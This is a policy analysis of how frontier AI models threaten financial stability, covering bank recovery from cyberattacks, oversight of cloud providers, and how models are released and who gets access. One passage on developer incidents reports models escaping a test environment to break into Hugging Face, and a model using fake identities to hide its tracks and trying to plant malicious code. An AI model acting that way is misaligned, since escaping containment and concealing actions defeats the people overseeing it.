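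A complete backup can still be wrong, because an intruder may have been changing records for a month. Suppose the last copy the bank trusts is 30 days old and the bank handles two million payments a day, so it has 60 million payments to put back. If its computers can process ten days' payments in a day, this takes three days. But if one payment in a thousand doesn't match other banks' records, staff have 60,000 cases to examine. At 20 minutes each, 100 people would need 25 working days. This work, called reconciliation, is especially difficult for transfers between two customers of the same bank, because no other bank has a record of them.

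Finally, the bank has to reconnect. Other banks and payment systems will want evidence that the intruder has gone before they accept the bank's messages, and the more cautious ones may take longer to agree. Until enough of them do, the bank can't do much business, even if its own systems are fully repaired.

A bank can rehearse only part of its recovery from a cyberattack. *Principles for Data Recovery From a Severe Cyber Scenario* (2023), published by SIFMA, the trade body for American securities firms, distinguishes steps that a firm can plan, test and speed up, such as a bare-metal restore, from those that depend on the attack, such as finding and removing the intruder. A bank that restores its systems in 36 hours during a drill will probably take longer to recover from a real attack.

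Market infrastructures can also restart critical work on a second system, built differently so that the same attack is less likely to disable both. *Cyber Threats and Data Recovery Challenges for FMIs*, published by the large clearing house LCH, notes that international guidance from 2016 already includes this option for them to consider. It means paying for two systems and the staff to run both, and it doesn't help if the attacker has corrupted the records that both systems use.

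### A recovery that could take years

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) includes a scenario for an attack of this kind. It came out on 14 July, six weeks before Bailey's letter. In Martin's description, a sophisticated attack on financial infrastructure overwrites data on hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. Many people might stop trusting their account balances and withdraw money, which could threaten financial stability.

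An earlier version of the scenario, the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, gives more detail. A hostile state or criminal group attacks one financial market infrastructure and encrypts both its systems and an available backup. The systems are completely down for at least a week and partly down for a few more weeks. Recovery could take months, with a strong possibility that some data are lost for good. Because the outage is much shorter than the recovery, the "years" in the 2026 scenario may refer to the time until complete restoration, not to years without payments.

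The scenario is a reasonable worst case rather than a forecast. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Even the earlier version is far from what regulators normally expect. Under international standards, market infrastructures should aim to restart critical systems within two hours. That is realistic when a machine breaks and a clean spare takes over, but much less so when the intruder is in the spare too.

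### Testing one bank and testing many

Supervisors can test a bank's defences with simulated attacks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* explains that testers in Britain's CBEST programme imitate real attackers to see how well a firm protects itself, detects them and responds. These tests provide good evidence about one firm's defences, but they can't show what would happen if its competitors and suppliers were in trouble on the same day.

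The ECB tested recovery on a larger scale in 2024. It asked 109 banks to assume that their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. All of them answered a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and show that it had worked. Each bank was mainly testing its own recovery. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told them to work on meeting their own recovery targets and on assessing their dependence on technology providers.

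The Bank of England's test in the same year was closer to what Bailey wants. According to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), providers and users of wholesale services worked through an attack on transaction settlement. They considered a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a prolonged one, and estimated the effects on operations, finances and confidence.

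When an attack is only suspected, other firms have to act before they know the facts. A bank that disconnects from a troubled counterparty protects itself, but if many banks do so, payments stop even where nobody has broken in. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that the Bank told important firms to consider how their own decisions during a disruption might affect financial stability. It also found that firms may be unable to move wholesale payments to another provider, because the services are complex and often built for particular customers. Having a second supplier on paper may therefore be of little use during an outage.

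British regulators have also asked firms to measure disruption better. A four-hour outage may delay very little at three in the morning but could leave other banks short of cash if it happens before the afternoon payment deadline. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and PRA joint publication* (2025), which summarises practices the regulators observed, mostly at large firms, the most mature firms now set limits on the value and volume of disrupted business as well as on the length of the disruption. FIN.'s *Regulators publish guidance on cyber response and recovery* (2025) adds that the regulators want boards to ask whether the firm has a clear plan for rebuilding its systems and data.

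A bank's plan for responding to a cyberattack can fail if many other banks are attacked at the same time. Suppose 20 banks have each hired the same specialist company to help after an attack, and the company can send out five teams. Each bank's drill goes well because no other bank needs help during it. If all 20 banks were attacked at once, 15 of them would have to wait. Supervisors can find this conflict only by comparing the banks' plans or testing them together.

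Shared failures can also happen without an attacker. The FSB speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial technology company Revolut, and services at several other firms.

### What one bank can ask of a cloud company

Bailey wants critical providers to be resilient, but most banks have little influence over them. If a bank pays $10 million a year to a cloud company with $100 billion in annual revenue, it provides 0.01% of that revenue and will usually have to accept a standard contract. The contract may promise a refund for an outage, but even a full month's fees would be about $833,000, which may be far less than the bank lost. The provider also can't let thousands of customers each send inspectors into the same data centre.

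APRA, the Australian regulator of banks and insurers, reviewed how firms use AI and found "limited evidence of specific provisions addressing audit rights" in their contracts with AI suppliers, as quoted by the blog Innovatex. It found similar gaps in provisions for telling customers about incidents and model changes.

According to the New York Fed, Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, told a conference that third-party risk in finance is worse than it was ten years ago. IBM sells technology to banks, so he knows the subject well but also stands to gain from concern about it.

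The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places duties on financial firms and sets terms for their contracts with technology providers. Firms must manage their technology risks, report serious incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their technology contracts. Contracts for important services must give the firm rights to inspect the provider and a workable way to leave. This strengthens a small bank's bargaining position, because the provider can't serve the European financial sector without accepting such terms.

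DORA also lets the three EU financial supervisory authorities oversee the most important providers directly. The authorities named the first 19 in November 2025, including the European businesses of Amazon's cloud service, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. They can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. If a provider cooperates but rejects a recommendation, the authorities can publicise this, and as a last resort national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

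Under Britain's critical third parties regime, the Treasury decides which providers are critical, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for the services those companies sell to the financial sector. They can require tests and incident reports, give directions and restrict a provider's business with financial firms. The rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. UK Finance's *Financial sector publishes its collective view systemic risks* listed dependence on a small number of technology and data companies among the sector's priority risks for 2025, and described the regime as still progressing.

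The strongest powers in both systems are hard to use. Ordering banks to leave a large cloud provider at short notice would cause much the same disruption as an outage. Inspections and early warnings are probably more useful, because supervisors can see all of a provider's customers while each bank sees only its own contract. British firms will also face stricter incident-reporting deadlines and closer scrutiny of third-party risk from March 2027, according to CIR Magazine's *Incoming FCA rules prompt call to test cyber response*.

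### What other authorities had already asked for

Bailey's requests overlap heavily with those of other authorities. The British joint statement of May covers the widest range of ordinary security work. It tells boards to learn about frontier AI and to consider insurance, and it warns about old systems that their suppliers no longer support. In June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies gave leaders in every industry five tasks, such as reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach and limiting who has access to critical ones. In August, Australia's two main financial regulators, APRA and ASIC, published *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), which lists questions for boards, including whether the firm has already decided who can shut down a system during an attack.

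| Authority | Patching | Recovery | Several firms at once | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey, August | Expect more flaws and faster patches | Restore from bare metal | Prepare for simultaneous failures | Critical providers must be resilient |
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, May | Fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers | Recover quickly | No mention | Track and manage outside software and services |
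| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Speed up patching; deal with old systems | Assume breaches and test plans | No mention | Vendors should act too |
| APRA and ASIC, August | Fix critical flaws in an acceptable time | Test backups and recovery | Prepare for failures that spread through the sector | Map shared providers and test alternatives |
| FCA, September | Find the bottlenecks | Keep important services running during urgent repairs | Share intelligence on common technology | Ask suppliers how they are preparing |

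Bailey goes further than the British statement on bare-metal recovery and simultaneous failure, the two points most relevant to systemic risk. The British statement gives individual firms more practical advice. The Australian paper covers both and is the most useful of the five for a board that wants to know what evidence to look for.

None of these statements created a new rule. The British authorities said in May that they were only bringing together existing messages, and the FCA said the same about its September review. Crisanto and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute of the BIS found that authorities in the countries they studied were likewise applying their existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience to frontier AI, with more emphasis on speed, rather than writing special regimes for it. The few additions they describe concern a firm's own AI agents and include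 keeping records of what the agents do and having a reliable way to stop them.

There are good reasons to rely on existing rules. New ones take a long time to introduce. DORA took more than four years from proposal to application, and a rule about a particular AI model would be out of date by then. A rule requiring banks to be able to recover applies whether the attacker is a person or a machine. However, the Financial Stability Institute exists partly to help supervisors apply international standards, so it is not a neutral judge of whether those standards are good enough.

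Supervisors can also press firms without changing the rules. Crisanto and colleagues report that Germany's regulator has set up a division for short, targeted technology inspections, and that Hong Kong's regulator is developing a new test of how well banks recover. The ECB told eurozone banks to submit plans for dealing with the new AI threats by 31 October, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

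### How ready firms are

The evidence suggests that firms understand the danger better than they have prepared for it. *The value of resilience*, a UK government paper, cites a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026 in which 82% of British financial firms named cyberattacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system, up ten percentage points from 2024. The survey result doesn't show whether firms could recover from an attack.

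The broadest recent account comes from Australia, where APRA and ASIC held nine meetings in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including banks, insurers and their suppliers. Participants' main message was that the industry needed to move from awareness to action. They saw promise in AI for defence but said few firms could yet use it in a controlled way on a large scale. Larger firms had begun to share their methods with smaller ones. Because some forms of sharing could break competition law, the regulators explained how firms can apply for an exemption.

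Meetings like these are limited evidence, because firms choose what to tell a regulator and the most concerned firms may be the most likely to attend. APRA and ASIC do not report how many participants had rebuilt a critical system in a test, or how long it took. The South Korean inspections in October are more persuasive, because inspectors examined firms directly and found deficiencies at almost a quarter of them.

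### Old advice

Much of this is familiar. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that their recommended actions "are not new, but are now urgent". GRC Report, writing about the Australian paper, called the regulators' answer "decidedly less futuristic" than the threat. The Basel Committee had already told banks in its 2021 principles to manage patches, map the systems that critical services depend on and test their resilience. Bailey has given similar warnings for years. ITPro's *British banks must explain their IT outage back up plans* reports that after failures in 2018 at the British bank TSB and the payment company Visa, Bailey, then head of the FCA, and Jon Cunliffe of the Bank of England said that operational disruption could affect financial stability.

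Old advice can still be right, as the attacks in Mexico and South Korea showed. But firms now need to act faster, so a patching time that was good practice in 2020 may leave a bank badly exposed today.

The objection is stronger as a claim about what firms will do. Many have known for years that they should patch faster and test their backups, and have not done enough of either. If they lack engineers, or can't replace a 30-year-old payment system without stopping payments, another reminder won't change that. The FCA's review supports this, since it found that the main difficulty was organisational readiness, not access to better models.

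Bailey's letter would put more pressure on firms if supervisors turned it into questions with numerical answers. They could ask each bank how many hours it needs to patch its payment systems and how long its last full rebuild on empty machines took, which would also reveal whether it has ever tried one.

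## What the letter asks of governments: safe release and access for defenders

Banks can patch faster and rehearse their recovery, but they have no say in who gets to use a frontier model. Bailey therefore asks governments to support safe and responsible release and deployment "on a global basis", in the FSB's wording. He warns that many countries still lack procedures for how companies develop, release and deploy such models, according to Cooban (2026), in *Advanced AI threatens the world’s financial system, watchdog says*.

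Bailey doesn't say what such a protocol should include, and the three stages he names call for different rules. Development rules would cover how a company contains a model while training and testing it. Release rules would cover who may use the model and when they get access. Deployment rules would cover what happens afterwards, such as who watches for misuse and who can withdraw the model.

That summer's incidents at AI developers happened mostly in the first stage. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were experimental and had escaped from a test environment. Days later, Cooban reports, AISI said that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to cover its tracks during testing and had tried to plant malicious code. Anthropic replied that the tests ran under "deliberately permissive conditions", with no specific restrictions on using the internet. A government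 check just before launch would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, and testing can be dangerous if the testers don't contain the model. Release is still the most important stage for banks, because it largely determines which models criminals can use.

### Who decides who can use a model

Anthropic began 2026 with the strictest form of control, giving Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing for defensive work. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 50 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Anthropic later expanded the project to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included the payment network Swift, the New York Stock Exchange and NATO.

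OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and used identity checks to decide how much help with security work each person could get. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the model is less likely to refuse a verified defender who asks for help with an authorised test, but it keeps its safeguards against harmful use. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI says it trained this version mainly to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The weak point of any such scheme is that an identity check doesn't establish what people will do with the answers or whether somebody else has stolen their account.

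In June, Anthropic combined the two approaches. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. Someone who gets around Fable 5's safeguards may therefore gain much of the capability Anthropic meant to keep for defenders.

Governments had some influence over these decisions but no formal veto. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and told the US government who they were. In Britain, AISI tests models with the developers' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator and can't forbid a release.

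The United States may have gone further. *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), a blog post, describes a US order that would give government agencies 30 days to evaluate a frontier model. According to the post, the order doesn't settle which standards the agencies should apply, what a developer can do if its model fails, or what the legal and commercial consequences would be. An anonymous blog is weak evidence for the details of an order, but these three gaps would be serious in any testing scheme. If a failed test has no consequences, the government learns that a model is dangerous but can do little about it. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones like AISI's Zero Energy range, which took five months.

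The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission real power over AI developers. It applies to general-purpose models wherever the developer is based, once the model is on the EU market or people in the EU use its output. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act can't make an American company offer its best model to European banks, and strict enforcement could give the company a reason to launch elsewhere first.

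| Arrangement | What it controls | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Which organisations can use the model | Anthropic |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | How much security help a verified user gets | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 | Which requests the public model answers | Anthropic |
| AISI testing | What people know about a model's abilities | AISI and the developer, by agreement |
| EU AI Act | The developer's duties in the EU | European Commission |
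| US export-control directive | Which countries' users get access | US government |

These controls can be combined. A developer could test a model with AISI, give it to selected defenders for three months and then release a version with safeguards. A useful international protocol would set the order of these steps, how long each should last and who can stop the process, all of which Bailey leaves to governments.

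### The export-control directive

Soon after Fable 5's release, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign users, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Officials were concerned that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. The US Commerce Secretary later allowed about 100 vetted American organisations, including banks, government agencies and infrastructure providers, to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the control after Anthropic added a safeguard that addressed the concern.

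Accounts differ on how many users lost access. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) says that Anthropic had to suspend the affected models for all customers to comply, and that this effectively halted Glasswing. Seers reports that the US administration at one point restricted Mythos to US nationals. These accounts may describe different stages of the same episode. They may also reflect the difficulty of applying a nationality rule, since an American bank employs many foreigners and Anthropic can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses a customer's account. If the rule applies to people and not to companies, switching the model off for everyone may be the only safe way to comply at short notice.

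The directive shows that a government with suitable powers can act within weeks. It also shows that nationality is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. A rule against foreign users would have kept Mythos 5 from a criminal in another country, but also from Swift, which is based in Belgium and carries payment messages for banks around the world. That rule would not have affected American criminals, though the restrictions on Fable 5 may have hindered them.

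The episode also created a new kind of third-party risk. A government's policy decision can remove a tool from firms in many countries at once, which Crisanto and colleagues call "sovereign access risk". Suppose a bank in Madrid uses a frontier model to sort 60 new vulnerabilities a week and its engineers can sort only 20 without it. If the bank loses the model for six weeks, it builds up a backlog of 240 unsorted vulnerabilities, and its supervisor can't restore access. A bank that relies on a frontier model for defence therefore needs a plan for losing it, as it does for losing its cloud provider.

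Anthropic's new safeguard satisfied the US government, but foreign authorities had to trust that judgement unless they could test the safeguard themselves. A shared protocol could at least require a government to notify other countries' financial authorities and explain its reasons before it cuts off their banks' access.

### Defenders without access

Restricting access to a model gives the defenders who have it time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use it, but leaves most defenders without it. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends largely on how far the work of those with access protects everyone else.

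Glasswing can protect banks outside it very well when they use the same software as everyone else. After Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix Firefox, every Firefox user could install the fixed version, including banks in countries with no Glasswing member. Giving access to the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used programs is therefore more important than giving it to each bank that runs them. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to search for flaws in a payment program that a local supplier wrote for six banks in one country. Those banks have to search it themselves or wait for someone else, possibly an attacker, to do it.

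Restricted programmes also create extra work for the banks outside them. Each patch that comes out of a programme shows attackers where a flaw was, so every bank has to install it quickly. The selected banks can use a frontier model to decide which patches are most urgent, but the others have to do this with their old tools.

Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of the countries that gained access in Glasswing's expansion:

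- in Europe: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- elsewhere: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea

India is the only country on the list that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income. Seven of the EU's 27 members are on it. Eleven of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions are missing, not counting the United States and Britain. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Mexico. In Mexico, one person with ordinary AI tools had just broken into nine government agencies. The list may be incomplete, and an organisation in one country can protect customers in another, so it is only a rough guide to who was left out. The FSB also consults about 70 jurisdictions outside its membership, most of them poorer than its members.

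The ESRB made the most detailed official complaint about unequal access. Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) describes inequalities between jurisdictions, between attackers and defenders, and between well-resourced financial firms and the rest. It calls for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate and timely access to new models. It also warns that giving access only to certain kinds of institutions, or only in some countries, would fragment the EU's single market in finance.

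Access alone wouldn't remove the third inequality. A small bank still has to pay for software licences, specialists and dealings with regulators, and these costs don't shrink in proportion to its size. A defensive programme that costs €2 million a year would take 0.02% of the income of a bank that earns €10 billion, but 4% for one that earns €50 million. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that firms can use frontier models together, which seems more realistic than expecting every small bank to run its own searches.

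One good argument against opening access too widely is that each new organisation has employees who could misuse the model or lose their passwords. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking access in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 22% with 50 organisations, 53% with 150 and 92% with 500. A developer can close a leaked account once it notices the leak. Theft of the model would be much worse, because the developer couldn't take it back. But wider access doesn't have to mean that more people hold a copy of the model, since customers normally use it on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines.

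The ESRB also accepts part of the case for restriction. It expects frontier models to help attackers more in the short to medium term and defenders more later, once firms have learned to use them. If this is right, holding a model back for a few months is useful, provided defenders can use the time to prepare. Defenders without access to the model gain much less from the delay.

### Four to seven months

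The length of the delay depends on how soon someone publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities. Once people have downloaded such a model, identity checks and export directives cannot take it back. Crisanto and colleagues cite AISI's July 2026 estimate that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by around four to seven months.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if attackers took that long to match it, they would do so between about 7 August and 7 November. Defenders can't spend the whole period searching for vulnerabilities, because users also need time to install the patches. The table subtracts 55 days for this, close to the average that Edgescan found for serious vulnerabilities in devices and networks. It leaves out the time needed to write patches. The 30-day suspension in the last row is hypothetical.

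| When an organisation gets access | Days to search if the lag is four months | Days to search if the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, at launch | 67 | 159 |
| 2 June, when news of the expansion appeared | 11 | 103 |
| 2 June, with a 30-day suspension | 0 | 73 |

Even a four-month lag left launch partners more than two months. It left organisations that joined in June almost no time, and a suspension could have used up what remained. The difference between four and seven months matters much more to latecomers, so a protocol that admits defenders in stages should do so within weeks. Faster patching helps everyone. If users installed patches within 14 days, an organisation that joined in June would have had 52 days to search, even with a four-month lag.

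Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Glasswing began, which fits AISI's range. But the lag varies by task. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had stalled partway through AISI's simulated attack, so an open-weight model may catch up on exploits months before it can complete a long attack.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, when the best closed model can do an eight-hour task, an open-weight model four to seven months behind can do one of about three to four and a half hours. One doubling later, the closed model can do a 16-hour task and the open-weight model one of about six to nine hours. Restricted models would then give their users a growing advantage.

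The estimate is probably an upper limit on how long restriction keeps an ability from attackers. The ESRB expects them to obtain comparable models eventually through leaks, theft, their own development or open access, and a leak or theft could happen on any day. Attackers also don't always need the best model. Those who hit the South Korean banks used models that anyone could get, so keeping Mythos from the public would not have stopped them.

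The problem continues after open-weight models catch up, because by then developers have usually announced a better model, which they may also restrict. A bank that got the equivalent of Mythos Preview in August would still lack Mythos 5. A short delay for each model can therefore keep the same countries permanently one model behind, which is why the ESRB fears that unequal access could become a lasting feature of European finance.

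### Finance ministers and AI developers

An obvious objection to Bailey's request is that finance authorities don't regulate AI developers. No finance ministry, central bank or financial regulator runs any of the arrangements in the first table. The companies chose their own users, the Commerce Secretary readmitted American organisations to Mythos 5, and the European Commission enforces the AI Act. The FSB concedes this limit when it promises to look at what it can do "within its mandate and expertise".

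Expertise is as much of a problem as legal power. A central bank knows what would happen if a payment system stopped for two days, but it generally can't judge whether a language model's safeguard would withstand a determined attempt to bypass it. It would have to rely on a body like AISI, which many countries don't have.

Finance authorities could try to oversee AI developers through the rules on third-party providers. If enough banks came to depend on a developer, supervisors in the EU or Britain might be able to designate it as a critical provider and inspect the services it sells to banks. That would help with outages and sudden loss of access but do little about attackers, because the rules cover only the services that financial firms buy, not what the developer offers to everyone else.

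The objection is weaker than it looks because AI authorities need information that only finance authorities have. A developer choosing 50 defenders in a country may not know which clearing house or small software supplier the country's banks can't do without. The central bank should know or find out, and it could give the developer or the government a ranked list before the next restricted release. It could also estimate what a sudden withdrawal of access would cost, so that the officials who decide on export controls can weigh it. Neither step would require a new law or an international body.

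Finance ministers also sit in cabinets with the ministers responsible for technology and trade, and Bailey's request makes most sense as an attempt to have finance ministers raise the matter there. But he gave them very little guidance. "Appropriate steps" could mean a licensing law, a testing institute or a phone call to a developer, and a minister who took any of these steps could claim to have done what the letter asked.

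### The G20 and the G7

The finance ministers and governors did not take up the request in Asheville, where much of the argument was about trade. Brown (2026) reports in *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* that language on large trade surpluses was among the points of disagreement. The US administration won backing for action against "non-market" policies from every G20 finance chief except China's, according to AsiaOne's *G20 finance chiefs except China back action on distorted trade* (2026).

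Another group of G20 ministers had more success with AI. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) reports that technology ministers adopted a consensus statement after a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, also in North Carolina. The statement covers AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains. The White House's science and technology office hosted the meeting with the US Department of Commerce, whose head had handled the Mythos 5 exemptions. The same governments could therefore agree, at least on a text with a broad and mostly economic agenda. Bailey's letter went to the finance ministers, who were further from the decisions he wanted to influence.

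In October 2023, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct under the Hiroshima AI Process, asking developers to test advanced models before and after release, report on their abilities and limits, and protect them against theft. These measures cover a good part of what a release protocol would need. But the code has no penalties, and it doesn't cover which defenders should get a dangerous model first or how to treat defenders in other countries. It also came out before models could carry out a long cyberattack by themselves.

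### Washington and Brussels

In 2026 the United States restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls and then, according to a White House official, planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. These positions are consistent because most leading developers are American, so Washington can control access without other countries' agreement, and a joint scheme would limit its freedom to do so. Governments without a leading developer would gain more from shared rules but have less to offer in return.

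American financial authorities did accept that advanced AI models had increased the risks to the financial system. They sit on the FSB's Plenary, which decides by consensus and said so in November. Agreement on who should control the models is harder to reach than agreement on the risk.

The EU acted faster on banks than on access for defenders. The ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter to the largest eurozone banks. At the end of July, the three EU financial supervisory authorities issued a joint statement on a consistent approach to the new risks. The statement built on those documents and on a European Commission action plan for cybersecurity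 and AI, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

On release and access, the ESRB mostly describes what it wants without saying how to get it. A footnote in its July paper refers to "policy options", but the main text doesn't list them. The ESRB calls for coordination between AI companies, software makers, banks and authorities, and suggests that interpreting and enforcing the AI Act could address some of the concerns. It also wants the EU to build its own capacity and expertise. That could eventually make Europe less dependent on American decisions, but the paper names only one prominent European developer, the French company Mistral.

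The ESRB also chose to issue a warning, the weaker of its two formal tools. A recommendation would have required the authorities it addressed to act or explain why they hadn't. The ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter and consider further action.

The mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios illustrates what it fears from a lack of access. In it, no financial institution in the EU has authorised access to a frontier model. Some try unauthorised ones, with limited success, while criminals attack small banks, other lenders and cryptocurrency companies. Most banks suffer only minor losses, though the authorities have to wind up or restructure one of them, and some cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt. The damage does not cause a systemic crisis. The ESRB attaches no probability to any of the scenarios.

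The paper compares possible future controls on AI models with past controls on encryption. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption software for security reasons, and relaxed most of those rules around 2000, when similar products were already available abroad. Open-weight models could weaken export controls on AI in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects its users, while attackers can also use a frontier model against other people's systems. A government therefore has a better reason to delay the spread of such a model, even if it can't stop that spread.

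### The FSB's work on adoption

The FSB itself made the most progress on the question closest to its mandate, which is how financial firms should use AI. Bailey said in August that it was also examining how firms could safely use frontier models for defence, as Martin reported. A bank that lets a model search its payment systems for flaws has to decide what the model may access, who checks its findings and how to stop it if it does something unexpected. That summer's incidents showed that stopping a model is a practical concern. But guidance on safe use helps only the banks that can get access to the model.

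Bailey wrote to the G20 again in October, before its meeting in Bangkok. The letter, which the FSB published on 12 October, highlighted AI among other risks such as volatile government bonds and private credit, according to Basar's report. Bailey also sent a paper on stablecoins and the finished practices for adopting AI with the letter, according to the FSB's *Cyber Resilience* page.

The FSB published the final version of its twelve sound practices, prepared at the request of the American G20 presidency, on 15 October. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the FSB describes them as a practical toolkit that firms can fit into their existing procedures according to their own risks. The FSB strongly encourages boards and managers to use the practices and says it will revise them as the technology changes.

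The practices cover how a bank should manage its own AI. The FSB didn't design them to answer Bailey's August request to governments, and they don't cover when a government should let a developer release a model. When the FSB consulted on the draft in June, it said it had not developed the practices specifically for the risks of frontier models, although several would help firms respond to those risks, RegTech Analyst reported.

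The Plenary met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November. Its statement about frontier models was firmer than Bailey's hedged wording in August. Members stressed the need to keep monitoring AI and discussed further work on operational resilience, on AI and fraud, and on whether to update earlier FSB publications. They also discussed the financial risk that companies borrowing heavily to invest in AI may struggle to repay if revenues disappoint.

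For 2027 the FSB named four priorities: AI, global stablecoins, financial firms other than banks, and cheaper and faster cross-border payments. The Japanese account of the meeting is detailed, but it mentions no plan for a common protocol on releasing models or for giving defenders in other countries access to them. None of the autumn publications on the FSB's cyber page mentions either subject in its title. The Plenary gave special attention to the views of emerging and developing economies, as it does once a year, and the FSB's regional group for sub-Saharan Africa met in Maseru that autumn. Neither the Japanese account nor the FSB's list mentions any discussion of access for poorer countries at these meetings, though both would have been natural places for it.

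Jurisdictions use different words for AI, including "super intelligence", according to a note to the Plenary's announcement. Governments that want a shared rule for releasing frontier models will first have to agree on which models it covers.

The FSB plans to publish its final 2027 work programme early that year, when Britain will hold the G20 presidency. A government with its own institute for testing frontier models will therefore set the agenda.
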